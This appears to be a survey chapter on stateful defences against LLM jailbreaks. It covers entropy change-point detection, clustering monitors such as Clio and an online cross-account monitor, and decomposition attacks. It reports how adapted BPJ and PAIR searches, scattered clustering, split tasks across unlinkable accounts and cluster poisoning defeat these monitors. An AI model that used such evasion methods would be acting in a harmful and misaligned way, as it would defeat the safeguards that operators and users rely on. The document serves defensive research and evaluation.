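| Version 2 | None | 0.73 | 67% | 0% |
| Version 2 | CPD Online | 0.73 | 65% | 33.8% |
| Version 2 | 10-token window | 0.73 | 66% | 13.5% |

With the first version of the guard, the gate avoided 7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of computing. F1 stayed level because the gate also removed some of the guard's false alarms. But the gate let through about 20 more of the 724 attacks, a trade-off an operator may not accept.

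The savings in the table come from the threshold that saved the most calls among those tied for the best F1 after rounding to two decimals. At the thresholds with the highest exact F1, the gate saved 22.3% and 16.7% of calls. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use these lower figures in their summary for general readers. With either choice of threshold, more than half of the prompts still went to the guard, a far larger share than Anthropic's hidden-state probe passed on.

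LLaMA Guard can recognise plainly worded harmful requests and role-play jailbreaks, but the gate passes it only prompts that shift away from the baseline, so it misses any that don't. All the attacks in this stream had optimised suffixes, so the test doesn't measure how many attacks of other kinds would be missed. An operator could also run the guard on the model's answers, but that would add back some of the computation the gate saves.

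### When there is no drift to add up

A running sum can only accumulate differences that are already in the scores. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested this with prompt injections spread over several steps of an agent's work. A detector scored each step from 0 to 1, with an alarm at 0.50, and the running sum counted only the part of each score above the typical harmless level of about 0.43. When the planted instructions told the agent to copy a code repository to an attacker, they added a median of 0.042 to the sum, compared with 0.015 for harmless insertions. With a broader set of file and download actions, the planted steps typically scored 0.41, below the harmless level, and added nothing. There were only four attacks in the first case and three in the second, but a score below the harmless level adds nothing whatever the sample size. Likewise, a suffix that keeps the model's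 entropy at or below the system prompt's median would add nothing to CPD Online's sum, however long it was.

Other detectors use similar sums. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up risk scores over the turns of a conversation, and *STAR* (2026) adds up shifts in a model's written reasoning to find hidden backdoors. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a sum over turns on six newer models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks split a harmful goal into four polite messages. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged only 12.1% of those, a slightly lower rate than the 15.1% it flagged among conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded. Each message looked harmless when scored, so there was no steady rise to detect. This shows that a running sum fails without the steady rise it relies on, though it doesn't test CPD Online, which works within one prompt.

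The direction in which entropy moves is also somewhat uncertain. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measured how entropy changes over a prompt, using estimates from inside three models. For harmful requests, it tended to fall on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 but rise on Gemma. The best measure of this trend separated harmful from ordinary harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94 on the first two models and 0.76 on Gemma. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the averages fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

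These were harmful requests without suffixes, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers, whereas CPD Online uses the model's final predictions. The findings therefore don't contradict the CPD Online results. But CPD Online responds only to rising entropy, and it was tested only on LLaMA 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Anyone applying it to another model family would first have to check that suffixes raise entropy there too.

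*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer et al., 2026) describes another detector, which measures uncertainty in the first ten tokens of the model's answer. CPD Online can stop a prompt before the model starts answering, but this detector can't.

### Guarantees, access and adaptive attackers

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, when false alarms are very rare, essentially no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM. The standard proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the measurement is after the change than before it. Neither assumption holds for CPD Online, because each token depends on the ones before it and entropy is only a stand-in for the ratio. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say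 that their detector doesn't inherit the guarantee.

The detector also needs the model's full token probabilities, which customers of closed models often can't get. The method requires no model training, but the operator still needs harmless prompts that resemble real traffic to set the threshold. In the main tests, the researchers also used attack prompts to set it, because they chose the threshold that gave the best F1.

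The six models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are far smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. All the attacks placed their optimised text after the request. The researchers leave two other cases to future work, attack text at the start of a prompt and instructions hidden in retrieved documents. A jailbreak that rewrites the entire prompt, as PAIR does, may have no point where normal text ends and attack text begins.

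The largest remaining gap is the lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the detector. Some of the suffixes were tuned to make LLaMA Guard classify a prompt as safe, which lowered the guard's recall, and the readable attacks were designed to avoid looking improbable, but none of the searches targeted CPD Online's running sum. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might look for suffixes that cause little change in entropy, but nobody has measured how hard such suffixes are to find or how often they would still jailbreak the model.

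## May 2026: Clustering related requests across accounts

CPD Online adds up weak evidence over the tokens of one prompt. A stateful filter can do the same over many requests, so it can detect an attack that no single request reveals. An attacker can make this harder by splitting the attack across several accounts. In May 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University described a monitor that groups requests by meaning across accounts and reviews a group once enough of its requests look suspicious. The approach comes from earlier work on image classifiers, where it looked very strong until researchers adapted their attacks to it.

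### Origins in image classification

Changing an image's pixels slightly can make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier finds such a change by trial and error, sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and watching the labels. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this series of similar queries instead of the altered image it produces.

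Their detector keeps a history for each account. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, which are close for pictures that look similar. The detector then averages the distance from a new picture to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history. If the average is too small, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.

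They tried two existing attacks against the detector. Both always succeeded eventually, but one needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms, and the other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that a detector that needs 50 stored queries and clears its history after each alarm can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. Both attacks triggered alarms at almost exactly this rate. An attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once, so the protection depended on how much an account costs.

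*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed this dependence by comparing each query with those of all users. Comparing one picture directly with a million stored ones took 23 minutes on the test server, so Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each picture instead. To make the fingerprint, it runs every short run of pixels through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and keeps 50 of the resulting hashes. It rejects any query that shares too many hashes with an earlier query. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and it rejected so many later queries that no attack succeeded.

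Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then evaded four stateful defences, including these two. The best adapted attack on each defence succeeded almost 100% of the time. Before adaptation, attacks on the strongest defence had succeeded close to 0% of the time. The defences were vulnerable because an attacker can learn something from each rejection about how the filter measures similarity. Unadapted attacks were enough to beat the detector that closes accounts. They averaged at most about 1,100 queries in this test, so an attacker needed fewer than 25 accounts.

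A filter with a looser definition of similarity would catch more of the adapted queries but also flag more harmless ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate that this trade-off allows. Harmless pictures can also be near copies of each other, such as successive frames from a security camera.

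Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore also checked whether the classifier's outputs were correlated over time. Outputs are correlated during a search because each query depends on the classifier's earlier answers, but Lee et al. don't expect this correlation for camera frames. With both checks, the detection rate reached 100% at a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier defence.

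### Why text is harder

An attacker can reword a request completely and keep its meaning, whereas an altered image has to look much like the original. A text filter therefore has to compare meanings, usually with embeddings, which is less precise than comparing pixels.

Similarity is also weaker evidence of an attack for text than for images. Blacklight relied on harmless users rarely sending nearly identical pictures, but a class of students may ask a chatbot the same homework question on the same evening. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* points out that a text filter must determine whether a group of similar requests is harmful, and must do so across all users' traffic if attackers can spread their requests over many accounts.

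Filtering is easier within a single session. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that stops people from extracting an application's hidden system prompt through a series of questions. It links each question to the most similar earlier one if their cosine similarity is high enough, and a small neural network classifies the pattern of links. In tests that included harmless conversations of several turns, it caught every attack and flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of harmless traffic, taking about 33 milliseconds per query. But Nayan and colleagues assume that all of an attacker's questions arrive in one session, and exclude attackers who work across accounts.

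A stateful filter cannot detect a search run outside the system it monitors. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector would miss attacks prepared entirely on another model. The same applies to a GCG search on an attacker's own copy of an open model, because the operator receives only the finished string. The filter can then help only if the attacker or someone else sends that string, or a close variant, again.

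### Clio, which groups conversations after the fact

Anthropic was already grouping conversations from many accounts by meaning in 2024, though not to block requests as they arrived. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for studying how people use Claude. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out private details. The system then embeds the descriptions and groups them by k-means clustering. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the groups settle. A language model then names and summarises the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy for staff to browse.

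Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio revealed several groups of accounts that were working together. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinating abuse and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play, much as people reuse a jailbreak. Tamkin and colleagues say that simple text matching would have missed several cases.

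They also used the clusters to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, looking for subjects that the classifiers often flagged but a language model rated as harmless. These included job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anyone who runs a filter could use the same method to find out whose harmless prompts it flags.

Anthropic doesn't act automatically on a cluster alone, because a suspicious cluster may include innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns shared by many conversations. Clio analyses past conversations in batches, so an attacker may have finished before anyone looks at the results.

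### An online monitor, step by step

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) try to catch such campaigns while they are under way. They cite a 2025 report from Anthropic that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

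Their monitor processes each request in six steps:

1. A standard monitor, a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system embeds the request together with the conversation so far.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster and finds the nearest.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, the request opens a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the nearest cluster, and the system updates that cluster's centre.
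5. The system stores the request and its score with the cluster, removes duplicates, and ranks the entries by suspicion.
6. A second language model reviews the request if its own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicious entries from other sessions. This model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it.

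Brown and colleagues tuned the threshold in step 4 but did not publish its value. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* later tested a version of this monitor against automated jailbreak search, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 and the running average of a cluster's members as its centre. The table applies these rules to four invented requests, whose embeddings have two numbers each so that a single angle gives each one's direction.

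| Request | Direction | Nearest centre | Cosine similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | None | None | Opens cluster A, centred at 0° |
| Second | 20° | A, at 0° | 0.94 | Joins A, whose centre moves to 10° |
| Third | 70° | A, at 10° | 0.50 | Opens cluster B, centred at 70° |
| Fourth | 50° | B, at 70° | 0.94 | Joins B, whose centre moves to 60° |

The third request is 60 degrees from the centre of cluster A, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

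The result depends on the order in which requests arrive. If the request at 50° had come third, it would have joined cluster A with a similarity of 0.77 and moved the centre to about 23°. The request at 70° would then have had a similarity of 0.68 and joined as well, putting all four in one cluster. K-means avoids this problem by going over the data repeatedly, but a live system has to place each request before later ones arrive. Brown and colleagues' system partly corrects for this by merging clusters that repeatedly match the same conversations.

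The rule for accumulated evidence adds up the highest *k* suspicion scores in the cluster and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires *k* earlier entries above a minimum score. Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Entries scoring 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 add up to 1.65 and trigger a review, even if the standard monitor refuses nothing below 0.8. A cluster of 1,000 homework questions scoring 0.05 each has a top-three total of 0.15, so a subject's popularity alone doesn't trigger a review.

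The second model is instructed to give more weight to evidence that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one. It is also instructed not to refuse a request just because the text mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises, and to treat everything in the stored conversations as untrusted.

### What it costs compared with reclustering

Reclustering all stored conversations for every new request would mean comparing every pair, so the computation would grow with the square of the number of conversations. Comparing the request only with cluster centres takes computation that grows roughly with the number of clusters. The table shows the difference for an invented service with 100,000 stored conversations in 1,000 clusters.

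| Method | Comparisons per new request |
|---|---|
| Recluster everything by comparing all pairs | About 5 billion |
| Search all stored conversations for the nearest | 100,000 |
| Compare with cluster centres | 1,000 |

The review in the last step takes much longer than these comparisons, but few requests need it. Brown and colleagues found that about 99% of requests took almost no longer than with a standard monitor alone. If the other 1% all went to the second model, a service with a million requests a day would need 10,000 daily reviews.

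### Results in simulated traffic

The main tests covered cyber misuse split across accounts, not optimised attack strings. A coordinating language model received a security exercise that the test policy prohibited, divided it into tasks that looked like ordinary engineering, and gave each task to a separate copy of a stronger model. The coordinator solved none of the exercises alone, but with these helpers it solved 37–40% of a difficult set. Split attacks could take more than twice as many actions as single-conversation attacks before a standard monitor detected them.

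Brown and colleagues mixed 50 such attacks into public recordings of harmless coding and web-browsing sessions, with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as attack conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if it contained any refusal. Both monitors used the same language model as the judge.

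| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more attacks at the same false-positive rate, a difference of only five or six attacks out of 50. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic, which shows how much the results depend on that traffic but not how well the monitor would catch other attacks.

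At a looser setting in the same traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor refused 9.0% at the same catch rate. In the slowest cases, the stateful monitor detected attackers after about 25 turns, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks.

Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the gap is between 6 and 12 points in the lighter traffic and 11 in the heavier. Both monitors did catch fewer attacks in the heavier traffic, although the lower false-positive rate there explains part of the drop.

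The false alarms would be a serious problem for a system that refuses requests automatically. One of the simulated streams had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the system would refuse about 400 harmless conversations. Even if the monitor flagged every attack conversation, at most about 40% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks. The share would probably be lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer.

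### Two months of red-teaming

Six people, including some of the paper's authors, then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They knew how the monitor worked and could see the suspicion scores and each request's cluster, so they had much more information than an outside attacker would.

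The exercise exposed two weaknesses. First, changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review because no single cluster held enough evidence. Brown and colleagues therefore had the monitor consider a set of nearby clusters for each request instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false alarms about harmless users. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

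The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the red-teamers split a task into steps within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which they attacked the second language model itself, planting text to mislead it.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues hadn't designed it to do. The red-teamers tended to reuse variants of a promising jailbreak, even after switching to a new user name, so the second model received several versions together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, which suggests that the improvement came from combining sessions and not just from having more text.

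These jailbreaks presented harmful requests as routine work, such as reviewing or debugging code. The exercise didn't test whether copies of one GCG suffix would cluster together when attached to requests on different subjects. The embeddings might separate the requests by subject, which would hide the suffix they share. Brown and colleagues also gave no false-positive rate for the exercise, and they acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

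### When every piece is an ordinary request

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, argue that clustering can't solve the problem of split tasks when attackers use accounts the operator can't connect. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of code, and the three pieces together make a harmful program. One attacker may control all three accounts, or three strangers may have asked by coincidence. If the requests are the same in both cases, the operator sees the same thing, so any filter has to treat both cases alike.

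This puts a price on protection. Suppose a task needs three pieces of code, and ordinary users send 40, 25 and 20 requests for them during one attack. The cheapest way to stop the attack is to block the third piece, which also refuses 20 ordinary requests. Blocking it half the time would refuse 10 on average and leave the attacker with a 50% chance. For an attacker who makes one attempt at each piece, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable success rate is

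max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Here *B* is the average number of ordinary requests refused per attack, and *D* is the number of ordinary requests for the piece that the fewest people ask for. With several tasks, *D* is the sum of that number across tasks. In the paper's collection of 91 tasks and 11,393 matching ordinary requests, *D* was 1,998. Even a filter that perfectly recognised what every request was for would have to refuse 17.5% of these ordinary requests to stop every attack.

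Sun and colleagues also tested practical filters, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor. They allowed each filter to refuse at most 1% of the matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, the clustering monitor stopped none of the attacks, and the best practical filter let 97.6% succeed. The clustering monitor's scores distinguished requests for the relevant kinds of code from unrelated traffic well (AUROC 0.97). But once the researchers had removed a telltale phrase from the ordinary requests, the scores were no better than guessing at distinguishing attackers from other people who wanted the same code (AUROC 0.50).

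This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' results, because their harmless traffic didn't consist of matched requests for the same pieces. But it suggests that their monitor would do worse where many people have legitimate reasons to ask for what the attacker needs. The argument is weaker for jailbreak detection, because ordinary users seldom send many versions of a disguised request for something harmful. A cluster of such requests can therefore be evidence of an attack no matter who sent them.

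Account information can change the outcome. If ordinary users keep returning through stable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, a perfectly informed filter could stop every attack on the 91 tasks by refusing only about 0.8% of matching requests. But if the attacker could try each piece twice, the success rate would rise to 37%, and with sixteen attempts it would reach 92%. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs more than the text of the requests, such as reliable ways of linking accounts, a real cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

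### Memory, forgetting and privacy

Linking accounts reliably requires collecting more information about users, on top of what a stateful filter already stores. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the monitor's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters. Varied traffic will keep creating new clusters, so the operator has to merge or delete some, or pay for more storage.

Deleting old data gives patient attackers a way to avoid detection. Blacklight suggested clearing stored data every day or two. According to Feng and colleagues, it estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset. That estimate relied on image attacks needing a very large number of similar queries. Some jailbreak methods need only tens of attempts, so an attacker could spread them over a few weeks.

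Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is partly why they stored compact encodings instead of pictures. Clio normally protects privacy in part by discarding small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 chats, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

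An online monitor needs even more access. Brown and colleagues' second model reads excerpts from other people's conversations whenever it reviews a request, so the operator has to store that text as well as the embeddings.

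## November 2026: Clustering tested against repeated jailbreak attempts

In red-teaming, the clustering monitor built by Brown and colleagues caught jailbreaks that people reused across accounts. Ivan Sabolić, Advik Raj Basani and colleagues from MATS Research, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities ran automated jailbreak searches against a similar monitor in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026). Their study is the most direct test so far of clustering against optimised prompts. The monitor stopped nearly all of the standard searches, but almost none after the researchers adapted them to it.

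### An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed"

The attacker in this test wants a prefix (text placed in front of a harmful request) that gets the request past the filter. After each attempt, the attacker learns only whether the defence blocked it. The attacker knows the defence's general design, but not its settings or what it has stored.

The attacker may also spread the attempts over many accounts, so the defender has to compare requests from all users. In this test the defender sees only the text of the requests. A real provider would usually have more information.

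The researchers used two existing searches. One is Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced on 17 February 2026. BPJ repeatedly changes a prefix and keeps the changes that get more test requests past the filter. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) tried it on two commercial filters that block dangerous biology questions. It needed about 660,000 queries and $330 to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to beat OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

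Each prefix also worked on harmful questions that the search hadn't used. The researchers scored the answers for specific technical detail. The average score rose from 0% to 25.5% on Anthropic's system, or 68% with extra prompting, and from 0% to 75.6% on OpenAI's. These results also relied on a hand-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusal training.

A search this long triggers very many flags. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and say an ordinary account would probably have lost access. They recommend monitoring traffic in batches, because they doubt a filter can stop BPJ by judging one interaction at a time. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, adds that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

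The other search is PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a readable prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR and reported that it needed an average of ten queries per success on Vicuna-13B, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. That version could read the target's replies. Sabolić and colleagues let PAIR see only the filter's verdict, which gives it much less information, and allowed it up to 9,600 queries per harmful request. BPJ could use up to 250,000.

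### The defence and the harmful requests

The defence has two filters. The query filter, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reads each request alone and blocks or allows it. Each request also joins the most similar cluster or starts a new one, as in Brown and colleagues' monitor. The cosine similarity threshold for joining a cluster is 0.6.

When a cluster reaches five different requests, a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads up to eight of them, starting with any that the query filter blocked. If it classifies the group as an attack, the defence flags the cluster and blocks every later request assigned to it. Otherwise, the model reviews the cluster again each time it slightly more than doubles in size, at 11, 23 and 47 requests, and so on. A harmless cluster that grows to 1,000 requests is therefore reviewed only eight times.

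The rule for a request *x* is

block *x* if the query filter blocks *x*, or if the cluster of *x* has a flag

Clustering can therefore only add to what the query filter blocks, so it may catch more attacks but can't correct the filter's false alarms.

This design is a simpler copy of Brown and colleagues' monitor. Their monitor calls a second model only if the current request looks suspicious by itself or the request's cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from other sessions. The second model then makes a decision about the current request. The version in this test reviews any cluster with five members and can block the whole cluster permanently. It also assigns each request to a single cluster, whereas Brown and colleagues' final version considers several nearby clusters. Nobody has measured how much these differences affected the November results.

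Sabolić and colleagues attacked the defence with 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. They chose 30 from the fifth of HarmBench that is hardest for BPJ and took the other five from the original BPJ study. Hard requests favour the defender because they need a longer search, which gives the system more similar prompts to group. Only one of the 35 concerns chemical or biological harm, the area where companies have put much of their filtering effort.

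An attack succeeded if the defence allowed a prompt containing the prefix and the unaltered harmful request. The researchers didn't pass these prompts to a protected model, so the success rates measure how often the filter failed, not how often an attacker would have obtained a harmful answer.

### Why unmodified searches fail

Against the query filter alone, BPJ succeeded on 77% of the harmful requests and PAIR on 80%. With clustering, BPJ succeeded on none and PAIR on three of the 35 (9%). With so few requests, BPJ's true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

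The defence works because an attacker searching for a jailbreak sends many versions of the same request. These have similar embeddings, so they fall into a few clusters, which the defence flags early. Suppose the query filter blocks 90% of test requests with one prefix and 80% with another. After enough attempts, the attacker can tell that the second prefix works better and build on it. Once the defence flags the cluster containing these requests, it blocks both prefixes every time, so the attacker can no longer compare them.

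Lost feedback is only part of the explanation. The researchers also tried a simpler attack in which a language model proposed thousands of prefixes without learning from any of the verdicts. It succeeded on 60% of the harmful requests against the query filter alone and on 11% with clustering. Since this attack didn't use feedback, clustering must have reduced its success by blocking prompts that the query filter would have allowed, because any prompt that lands in a flagged cluster is blocked, however harmless it looks by itself.

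The defence has no such advantage at the start of an attack. Until a cluster has five members, only the query filter can block its requests, so an attacker who succeeds within four attempts never faces a review. Clustering protects against persistent attackers, but the defence still needs a query filter that can withstand the first few attempts.

Results were similar on ten easier requests. BPJ beat the query filter on all ten within about 12,000 queries, but with clustering it failed on all ten, even after 30,000. The defence flagged each attack's cluster within its first five queries. PAIR also did badly when the researchers replaced the query filter with three other models, succeeding on 7–13% of 15 harmful requests.

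PAIR's 9% success rate depends on how much effort each side makes. After some tuning, PAIR succeeded on about 26% of requests within the same budget and on 49% with ten times as many queries. The researchers then improved the query filter's instructions, and the tuned PAIR failed on all 15 requests in that test. The new instructions did not increase false alarms on harmless prompts. An operator can therefore make a stateful defence much stronger by improving the ordinary filter inside it.

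### Three requirements, and how often adapted attacks defeated them

According to Sabolić and colleagues, a clustering defence must group an attack's requests together, recognise the group as harmful, and avoid blocking too many harmless users. They then adapted the searches to make the defence fail at each of these tasks in turn.

Attacks that undermined the grouping succeeded on 97–100% of the harmful requests, and those that undermined the review of the group succeeded on all of them. An attack on the third requirement made the defence block many more harmless prompts. The table compares the results for the other two requirements, which concern catching attacks.

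| Search | Query filter alone | Clustering, unmodified search | Clustering, grouping undermined | Clustering, review undermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The adapted searches did better against the whole defence than the unmodified ones did against the query filter alone. The researchers think this is because the adaptations also made individual requests harder for the query filter to recognise. Some of the adapted searches' success may therefore be due to a weak query filter as well as weak clustering. Better instructions for that filter helped only a little. PAIR adapted to undermine the grouping still succeeded on 87% of requests against the version that had completely stopped the tuned PAIR.

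Keeping the settings secret didn't help much either. In the main test of undermined grouping, the attacker assumed the correct embedding model and thresholds, which is the worst case for the defender. When the attacker assumed a different embedding model, BPJ still succeeded on 89–91% of requests. In a smaller test with 13 requests, it succeeded on 77–100% when the attacker had to guess the similarity threshold. A wrong guess could lengthen the search, but the median stayed at or below about 3,200 queries.

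The defence is vulnerable because both the embedding and the second model's verdict on the group depend on text the attacker writes. The earlier image filters had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues found that an attacker could also beat defences against split-up tasks by learning from their verdicts alone, succeeding 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who didn't adapt.

These results don't rule out every stateful defence. The study's two designs both group requests by the similarity of their embeddings, and Sabolić and colleagues say that a defence that links requests in some other way may not have the same weaknesses. Even the adapted searches usually needed a thousand or more attempts. If many came from one account, or from accounts the provider could connect, the provider might notice the activity without comparing the text. The study didn't test this, because its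 defender had no account information.

### Other ways of grouping requests

If raw text is too easy to manipulate, a defender might group requests by something else. The researchers therefore built a second defence modelled on Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations. It represents each request in three ways:

- an embedding of the request itself
- an embedding of a short, neutral summary that a language model writes
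- a hidden state from Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier

A request joins an existing cluster if it is close enough in any one of these three ways. The study set the thresholds at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose a new request has similarities of 0.3, 0.75 and 0.5 to a cluster. The first defence would have excluded it because the raw texts differ, but this one adds it because the summaries match.

The Clio-style defence also uses a model to give each request a concern score from 1 to 5, and applies a stricter check to those that score 4 or 5. It arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so a flag on a broad group applies to every cluster within it. This should help when an attack is spread over several clusters.

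Unmodified BPJ again failed on every request. BPJ modified to undermine the grouping succeeded on 94%, compared with 97% against the simpler defence. The hierarchy flagged parts of the attack, but not enough to stop the search.

The researchers also tried clustering only on hidden states from the middle of Qwen3Guard, which also served as the query filter. They expected this to be harder to beat because a safety classifier's hidden states may represent attacks better than a general embedding does, and because the attacker would have to get past Qwen3Guard's verdict while also avoiding being clustered by its hidden states. Those two goals could conflict, and a similar conflict had slowed attacks on RTV, the detector that replaced JBShield. The adapted search still had a high success rate, so any conflict was too weak to protect the defence.

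### The cost to harmless users

To measure false alarms, Sabolić and colleagues started with 803,108 opening prompts from five public chat collections. They removed every prompt that the collections' own labels or several AI judges marked as harmful or doubtful, which left 560,144 real user prompts. In each test, they sent the defence 20,000 harmless prompts to build up its clusters, then mixed the attack into more harmless traffic.

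The query filter alone blocked 0.35% of harmless prompts. Adding clustering raised this to 3.5% even when nobody was attacking, so clustering caused about nine in ten of the false alarms. One wrong decision about a cluster affects every later user who asks about something similar, and an attacker can exploit this. With 250 requests, or 0.1% of all traffic, an attacker raised the false alarm rate by a further 5.2 percentage points. The researchers calculated that the best possible choice of targets would have raised it by 9.4 points.

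| Situation | Harmless prompts blocked | Blocked per million |
|---|---|---|
| Query filter alone | 0.35% | 3,500 |
| Clustering, no attack | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| Clustering, attacker sends 0.1% of traffic | 8.7% | 87,000 |
| Same number of requests, best possible targets | 12.9% | 129,000 |

The 5.2-point increase means the defence blocked about 50 extra harmless prompts for every request the attacker sent. Someone who only wanted to disrupt the service wouldn't need a working jailbreak. The operator would then have to either keep refusing harmless prompts or remove the flags and weaken the defence.

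Even without such an attack, 3.5% is a very high rate for a filter that refuses requests automatically. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack and the defence caught all of them, only about 3% of the prompts it blocked would be attacks. Cunningham and colleagues say that refusals and computing costs limited the use of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, even though those classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.38%. The later system's rate was 0.05%, one-seventieth of the 3.5% here, but it covers far fewer kinds of harm.

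Real users might trigger even more false alarms than the table shows. The researchers removed mild profanity, role-play templates and other borderline prompts from the harmless pool, so they describe their false-alarm rates as a lower bound for a deployed defence. Public chat collections may also differ from a provider's own traffic.

Both filters in the defence are general-purpose models following written instructions. A company could train classifiers for the task, as Anthropic does, or improve the instructions for the cluster review. The study didn't test these changes, but either might reduce false alarms.

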